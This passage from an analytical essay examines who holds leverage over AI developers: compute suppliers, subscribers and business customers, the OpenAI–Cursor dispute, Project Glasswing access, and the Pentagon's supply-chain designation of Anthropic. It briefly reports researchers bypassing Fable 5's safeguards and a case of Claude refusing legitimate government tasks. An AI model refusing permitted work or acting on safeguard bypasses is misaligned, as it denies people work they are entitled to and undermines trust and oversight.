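A supplier's first problem in withholding compute is that it has few customers as large as Anthropic. The firms that build data centres for Anthropic carry them on their own balance sheets, and Global Data Center Hub points out that they can finance the construction because Anthropic has promised to pay. If a supplier drives Anthropic out of business, it may be unable to repay its lenders.

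Many suppliers have also invested in the developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and use its models. Besides Broadcom's notes, Forlini lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A supplier that cut off Anthropic would lower the value of its stake, risk its loans, and might break its own products. Microsoft was in a similar position in 2023, when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and kept providing the company with computing power.

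Breaking a contract to cut off a developer's compute is expensive, and it frightens other tenants. A company new to renting out data centres would find it harder to sign a ten-year lease after switching off its biggest customer over a dispute. Rival suppliers also weaken the threat of a cutoff, since they could offer the developer capacity and win its business for years. A developer that already has a second supplier can refuse demands even when refusal would ruin a developer with only one.

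A real breakdown would change several of these incentives. A supplier hesitates to hurt a customer that pays and whose shares are valuable, but it has less to lose by closing the account if the payments have stopped and the shares have collapsed. It might do better still by backing one faction. A cloud provider that holds a stake in the developer, is owed money by it and hosts a copy of the model could offer capacity on credit to the faction it preferred and refuse it to the other. The provider still could not direct the model itself, but it would have helped decide which faction controlled it.

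Suppliers can also use what they know about a developer. They see how much capacity it orders, and those that sell its models may test them. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards before the model's suspension in June 2026.

### How a shortage changes the balance

During a chip shortage, a supplier that ends a lease can find another tenant, but the current tenant has nowhere to go. The 90-day notice clause in the Colossus lease therefore gives SpaceX much more power than it gives Anthropic in a shortage. When chips are plentiful, SpaceX has less of an advantage because it risks an empty building and Anthropic can move.

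The signs in late 2026 point to a compute shortage. Anthropic reported in its filing that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had. SpaceX described a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity" to the SEC. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors on 20 October that at current prices new capacity paid for itself in less than a year, according to IBTimes UK. Both companies were selling shares or reporting to investors when they made these statements, and strong demand was good news for them. But Anthropic also acted as though compute was scarce when it more than doubled its monthly commitment to SpaceX and gave up the right to leave in November.

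Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, including storage and networking. That is roughly $3,850 a chip each month, or $5.30 an hour. The price per chip under the October terms can't be calculated without the number of chips, so the rise to $3.1 billion may reflect a higher price, more capacity or both.

A supplier that recovers its costs quickly can be more willing to risk losing a tenant. If SpaceX recovers the cost of its chips within a year, losing a tenant in the second year would reduce its future profit but leave no debt on the hardware. A supplier that needs five years of rent to repay its lenders has to be much more patient with a tenant in trouble.

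In a shortage, the supplier may also want to keep the chips for itself. Musk gave this as his reason for wanting a short lease, and Anthropic is most at risk if Grok improves enough to need more capacity. Anthropic has some protection at Colossus 1 because of the problems that made the site awkward for SpaceX's own work. Those problems do not apply to the newer site, where Anthropic now has part of its capacity.

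Shortages end, sometimes quickly. If demand for AI fell while the data centres now under construction opened, suppliers would compete for tenants and rents would drop. Anthropic could then use its own right to leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice, or demand a lower rent to stay. It could not do the same with Amazon or Google, because it would still owe them minimum payments for years.

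## What customers and users can refuse, and what they can lose

Anthropic owes Amazon and Google minimum payments for years, while many of the customers who provide the money can leave with little or no notice. The power this gives them depends on what they would lose by leaving. A person who chats with a model for free would lose much less than a company that has built its product on one. A bank that the developer has given access to an unreleased model may be unable to get anything like it elsewhere.

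In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press it to change, which he called voice. People who feel loyal to an organisation tend to complain for longer before they leave.

Wu (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, arguing that a competing model may not be a real alternative if people cannot bring their established ways of working to it. A novelist who has spent a year teaching a chatbot her style can open an account elsewhere in five minutes, but she has to start the teaching again. Leaving therefore harms her much more than it harms the developer. The developer also risks less by ignoring her complaints, because she has nowhere better to go.

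### The public and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the reaction, describes users who had put substantial work into learning the old model's quirks and building routines around its output. Some relied on GPT-4o for their business and complained that they had no notice.

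OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours after a flood of requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It helped that the protesters were paying, that they had one simple demand, and that OpenAI still had the weights, so its managers could grant the demand in a day.

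Their complaints kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that the complaints had shaped the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. For a service with a billion users, 0.1 percent would be a million people. If OpenAI counted free users in that percentage, the figure also understates demand, because people with free accounts could not choose the model.

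The second protest was louder, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. By then OpenAI had given notice, most users had moved to newer models, and losing the remaining enthusiasts would have done it little harm.

The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 percent cited the lack of an equal alternative. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2 percent were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts. People who use a protest hashtag are also unlikely to be typical users, so the figures describe the protesters' arguments better than what ChatGPT users as a whole want.

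Users do not always press for a safer model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much, and later listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Many of the protesters valued GPT-4o for the trust and emotional support they found in it. A developer that always gave way to such protests would find it hard to withdraw a popular but harmful model.

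A developer can also change what people are using without removing any of the options they can select. In September 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Users who don't notice such a change can't complain about it or leave because of it.

Suing is a poor option for a single subscriber. Consumer contracts commonly let the company change or withdraw a model and limit the damages it owes, and in the United States they often send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Even a subscriber who won would probably get some money back rather than the model. Larger customers can get better terms in advance. OpenAI (2026) let business, enterprise and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven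 weeks longer than everyone else.

### Businesses that build on a model

A business usually connects its software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from any program with a valid key. Switching to another developer's model can take only a few lines of code, but the business then has to rewrite instructions it had tuned to the old model, test the results, and check that the new contract protects its customers' data. This may take weeks, though a company that has done the work in advance can switch in an afternoon.

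Some businesses left Anthropic when its service became unreliable in early 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, the Claude API was available 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Established cloud providers typically maintain 99.99 percent, which would have meant 13 minutes of downtime. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, said he preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but had moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

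His departure did not visibly hurt Anthropic. Its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion two months later. Anthropic had too few chips for its existing customers, so each one that left freed capacity for the rest. Customers' threats to leave are weakest during such a shortage, because the developer can sell the computing power they used to somebody else. In a slump, losing customers would hurt Anthropic much sooner.

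Developers respond to shortages by rationing. Anthropic changed its usage limits in late March. OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for other products. The app was to close on 26 April and the API in September, so businesses that had built on the API had until September to find a replacement. Wu gives another example from February 2026, when OpenAI removed from its API the version of GPT-4o that followed the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI had published no permanent copy of that version, so businesses that had tuned their software to it could not pay to keep it.

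A business has more money at stake than a subscriber and can sue over a broken contract. But the usual remedy for an outage is a credit on the next bill, and most service contracts limit claims for lost profits, so a second supplier offers more protection than the right to sue.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after the model's launch, led the law firm Steptoe to warn businesses against letting anything critical depend on a single model. A second cloud account for the same model would not have helped, because the suspension also covered copies on other companies' clouds. A backup has to come from a different developer or be an open-weight model that the business can run itself.

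### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor in 2026 tested how well this works for a large customer. Cursor is a code editor that sends programmers' work to whichever AI model they choose. SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that the company would end its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the date. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it had but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

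OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. The proposed date was exactly 90 days after the purchase, so the period was probably 90 days. OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained on the output of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything.

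Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of user traffic. He had good reason to play down the loss, and the figure does not show how many customers used those models for their hardest tasks. But Cursor had other suppliers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

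Cursor's users could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would have worked for chat and for tasks given to an AI agent in the editor. It would not have covered autocomplete, cloud agents or scheduled automations, and users would have paid OpenAI separately. OpenAI's own coding extension was another way to use its models in the editor.

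OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended it without setting a new cutoff date. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

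Without those terms it is hard to say who gave way. OpenAI had complained about misuse of its models' output, so the new protections may be what it wanted from the start. Clubic also repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Nobody has confirmed either. A cutoff would have sent some programmers who use Cursor to Claude or Grok, which were in the same menu. Because Cursor had other suppliers, SpaceX had less to fear from a cutoff and OpenAI had more revenue to lose.

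Both companies had leaders who could change course. But if OpenAI's board had been deadlocked that autumn, and nobody had felt entitled to extend the contract, the notice would have taken effect on 12 November without further decision. Customers could protect themselves by negotiating the reverse of OpenAI's clause, a right to leave and recover prepaid money if control of the developer changes. That right would help after a sale or an open takeover of the board, but it would be harder to invoke against a faction that gained influence without a change of ownership.

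### Who got Claude Mythos first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use in total.

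Anthropic drew up the list itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* calls this a unilateral decision by a private company about the limits of access. The White House opposed a larger list later that month, but on 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those given access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

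Members gained time to start repairing flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By early June the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could also learn from a tool that their smaller competitors could not buy. Until a repair is ready, knowing about a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so Anthropic had to trust its members not to misuse or leak what they found.

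Those left out still benefited from some of the work. Anthropic used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and everyone who installed the fix became safer. But a hospital or small bank with its own software got no help finding flaws in it. On 23 April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber more widely, to thousands of vetted defenders, though that model was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws.

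The advantage may have been smaller than Anthropic claimed. The Next Web reports that Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect a flaw whose discovery Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. His test doesn't settle the matter, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. The lead was also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On 6 October it opened a programme for qualified security professionals, with three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

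Several of the first members already had power over Anthropic. Broadcom is one of its main suppliers, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are suppliers that have also invested in it or agreed to. Their software is so widely used that any sensible list would probably have included them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic was repaying a favour. Still, the companies best placed to pressure Anthropic were among the first to get its strongest cyber model. They can also make themselves heard without a social media campaign. Anthropic worked closely with the first members for weeks before it expanded the programme.

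Members' privileged access still depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic could remove a member, raise the price or add conditions, and an ordinary member such as JPMorganChase would have no copy of Mythos Preview to fall back on. Amazon is less exposed because it hosts a copy, which members can also reach through Bedrock. Amazon could probably keep using and selling that copy if Anthropic stopped functioning.

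Somebody must also maintain the list, and if governance fails, whoever controls the accounts could admit an ally or remove a critic, and the public would have no way of knowing. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could record who has access and why, but Anthropic's staff or a cloud provider would still operate the accounts.

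### Whether a billion users are a power centre

More than a billion people use AI models. As a group they could have a lot of influence, because they provide revenue and many of them vote. But they are spread over several competing developers, most have never met, and each gains little by acting alone.

If 100,000 people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription to Claude, Anthropic would lose $6 million a quarter, less than 0.05% of its $16.8 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Removing a tenth of that revenue would take 28 million cancellations. A much smaller number of large business customers could cause the same loss by leaving, and their managers can make that decision in a meeting. People on free accounts have even less financial leverage because the developer saves the cost of serving them when they leave, though it also loses people who might have paid later.

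Users can leave quickly without an organiser if they all react to the same news. A large theft of private conversations might drive millions away in a week, as in a bank run. Since Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed, their departure could push it towards insolvency. But leaving only reduces a developer's revenue. Users who left because it had dismissed its safety staff, for example, could not rehire them.

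Political pressure could achieve more, since a legislature can impose rules on every developer at once. But it takes months or years and requires users to agree on a demand. Supporters of GPT-4o objected to safety measures that changed how the model behaved, while other users want stricter measures. Politicians who hear from both groups can side with the one they already agree with.

A billion users are therefore more a source of power for others than a party to a dispute. A government can say it is protecting them, and a faction inside a developer can cite them when it asks suppliers for credit. Whoever controls the service receives their money as long as they keep paying.

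### When nobody can answer for the model

If a developer could no longer take responsibility for its model, its users would first lose their voice, meaning their ability to change decisions by complaining. When users objected to losing GPT-4o, OpenAI's managers could restore it in a day because they had the authority. A company with two rival boards might receive the same complaints but have nobody who could act on them. Support staff could still reset passwords, but no one could promise customers that the model would exist next month.

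Customers and users could still leave, and leaving would be easier for those who had prepared. Users could take their conversations and files elsewhere if they had saved copies, but would otherwise depend on the service staying up. Businesses with a second supplier could move before the first one failed. If many customers moved in the same week, the remaining developers might not have enough chips to serve them all, and new customers could have to wait behind existing ones.

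If a developer failed, customers who buy its model through a cloud provider could still deal with that provider. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has a contract with Amazon, which could tell it how long the hosted copy would keep running. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic would have a claim against the failing company itself. In bankruptcy, that claim would usually rank with those of other unsecured creditors, behind lenders with claims on particular assets, and the bank's prepaid credits could be worth very little.

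Users would find it harder to respond to capture than to collapse. A faction that had taken over a developer would want the revenue, so it would have good reason to keep prices steady and the service reliable. It could change the model's behaviour on a few political questions, or reserve a stronger version for its friends, and most people would see no difference in the answers they use for work. Those users would have no reason to leave, and their subscriptions would help pay for the faction's computers.

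## The state as a customer: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic in early 2026. Most dissatisfied customers can only complain or stop paying, but the department also ordered its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which produced the fullest record so far of a powerful customer contesting a developer's right to set terms. Anthropic's governance worked throughout the dispute, so the record concerns a developer that could still respond to the government.

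### The contract and its two exclusions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency also cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

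Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon, which could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also includes weapons development among the permitted uses. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

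These exclusions were only promises in a contract. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitoring software cannot block anything. If an official had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably not have known.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not have satisfied him.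 He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about a secret military operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that month. According to RedState, Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's part in it. Amodei said publicly that his company had never objected to any particular operation.

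### Three days to answer

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and would never let them hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier's products from their systems and contracts. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

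Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military work.

Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended in early September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all use.

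### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes that use similar names for the risk but define it differently. Challenges under one of the statutes must go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
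| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

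Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the first definition, because openly insisting on contract terms is not subversion by an adversary. She also found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

She found that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions she was reviewing. Its main claim, which the government later dropped, was that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude after deployment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, which officials based largely on the company's statements to the press.

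A month later the Pentagon won *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense of arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates its own product. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

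The majority's argument about training matters most for effective control. Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but it decides how to train the next version and could train it to refuse uses that the contract prohibits. MeriTalk quotes Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

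Anthropic answered that this was a new theory, adopted after the old one had failed. In a filing quoted by Law&Crime, the company said Hegseth now feared it would secretly add limits before deployment that the Pentagon's tests might miss. The evidence that Anthropic would do this is thin. The majority noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users, and Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode supports the narrower worry that a model's training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

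Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" by the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". That phrase appears in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

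I find her reading more natural, since a list that begins with sabotage suggests hostile acts. But the majority has a point, because the same list includes extracting data, which a supplier can do without malice. The ruling might reach further, according to the National Law Review, since a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. These examples are lawyers' extrapolations, and no court has ruled on them. If the lawyers are right, the Pentagon has a legal ground for excluding any developer that keeps the ability to stop or change its model.

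The different definitions explain how one designation could fall and the other survive, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. The majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had worked with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Evidence supports both views. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's exclusions and advocacy until it wanted new terms, which suggests that the refusal started the dispute. But a wish to punish Anthropic would better explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing even civilian business with the company.

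The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give the notice that the statute requires before an exclusion, calling it harmless because notice would not have changed the outcome. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued that a government that distrusts a model can stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), but the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break". They also doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion.

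### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected to the skipped notice and argued that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier decisions on fair procedure and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation.

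The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The rehearing request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Anthropic could also go to the Supreme Court.

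In California, Lin's permanent injunction remains in force. The government appealed her earlier, temporary order in April (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), but a later National Law Review article reported no further action after her final judgment. Unless a higher court changes one of these rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it, while other agencies can still use Claude.

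### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's argument applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith. An officer planning an operation has to know that the software will do what it did in training, and cannot stop to negotiate with a supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Fifteen supported Anthropic, including one from retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services, so not everyone with military experience shared his view of what the armed forces need.

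The government also has a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Congress can forbid a use of AI that it considers dangerous. If Anthropic thinks surveillance law is out of date, it can ask Congress to change the law, as any other company can. A company's veto over how the government uses AI would be especially hard to defend if only one developer had a model good enough for the job.

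Anthropic's case starts from the ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. A developer also knows more than its customers about where its model fails, so a careful buyer would want to be warned that Claude is not ready to select targets. Anthropic stated its two exclusions openly before the Pentagon relied on Claude for any excluded use, so the Pentagon could plan around them. The word "lawful" is also not neutral, because government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is legal, and years can pass before a court reviews their answer.

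If Hegseth had many other suppliers, as he said, the Pentagon could protect its operations by buying from them, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. Punishing the supplier as well does little for reliability, but it shows other developers that they too could be punished for refusing. When a company faces ruin if it refuses, the state, not the company, in effect decides which uses are safe.

The need for reliable tools justifies removing Claude from weapons systems and military networks, but not forbidding an aircraft engine maker from using Claude for its payroll. The rulings so far have had roughly this result, leaving the ban on Pentagon work in place but not the ban on all other business.

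### What each side could not easily give up

The Pentagon had trouble ending its business with Anthropic. It banned contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work but required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also kept seeking a contract after announcing the ban, telling Anthropic that "we are very close here".

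The government's interest grew after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April. Lin wrote in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". She took this as evidence that officials did not really believe the company would sabotage its models. These discussions are weaker evidence against the Pentagon than against the government as a whole, because civilian agencies could lawfully use Claude by then. After Lin's temporary order in March, the administration had cleared government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

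Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of its annualised revenue at the time. The company was much more worried about losing other customers, and gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the designation, calling this a "relatively contained risk" to one company at a time of military conflict. Anthropic still grew rapidly that spring, though it might have grown faster without the designation.

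Hegseth's first announcement was a greater danger to Anthropic because Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for customers and compute, and these cloud providers also do business with the Pentagon. Taken literally, its ban on any business with Anthropic would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If they had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic would have lost many of its customers and most of its compute at once, without any court or regulator having to act on the model itself.

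The cloud providers soon had less reason to fear losing their Pentagon contracts. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Her order in March then blocked the broader ban. All three providers kept selling Claude, but this is poor evidence of what they would do if the courts upheld a ban. A provider might then give up its income from Claude to keep the US government as a customer.

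Smaller contractors may be more cautious. The surviving ban covers products they use in performing a Pentagon contract, and the National Law Review says it is unclear whether this includes an accounting tool built on Claude or software that staff share across many projects. Mondaq notes that contractors have no duty to remove Claude without written instructions from the Pentagon, but some that depend on military orders may drop it entirely before then to avoid the risk.

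### If nobody could have answered Hegseth

Anthropic could refuse because Amodei had the authority to speak for it and his colleagues supported him, or at least did not stop him. It went to court on 9 March, five days after receiving formal notice. A developer with a deadlocked board might have let Hegseth's three-day deadline pass without answering, which he could have treated as a refusal. It might also have missed the statute's 60-day deadline for a challenge in the D.C. Circuit.

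The two exclusions would also have lost most of their force, because a breach would have had no consequences unless somebody learned of it and complained on the developer's behalf. Refusals that Anthropic had trained into the deployed model would have lasted longer, because nobody has to enforce them day to day.

A faction that captured a developer could instead open negotiations by giving up the exclusions and agreeing to all lawful uses. In return, it could ask for large contracts and for the government to recognize it as the legitimate management. To the public, this would look like the end of a tiresome dispute. The government could also offer the same bargain to whichever faction it preferred and threaten the other with a designation. The government would still need the winning faction to run and improve the model, since excluding a supplier does not give an agency the supplier's weights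 or staff.

The Pentagon would have a better case for a designation against a leaderless developer than it had against Anthropic. Nobody could promise to repair the model or say who had approved the latest update. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, the Pentagon would not have to show that anyone at the company meant harm. But a designation would scare away contractors whose payments the developer needed and make the company harder to rescue.

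## The state as a regulator: suspending and rationing a model

The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work, but it could not stop a bank or a student from using the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and made Anthropic withdraw two models from every customer in the world. The department sent a letter threatening penalties, and Anthropic's own engineers switched the models off. The government did this without owning Anthropic or running the computers that served those customers.

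### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the Fable launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Thursday evening, senior officials had heard that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

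Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models online.

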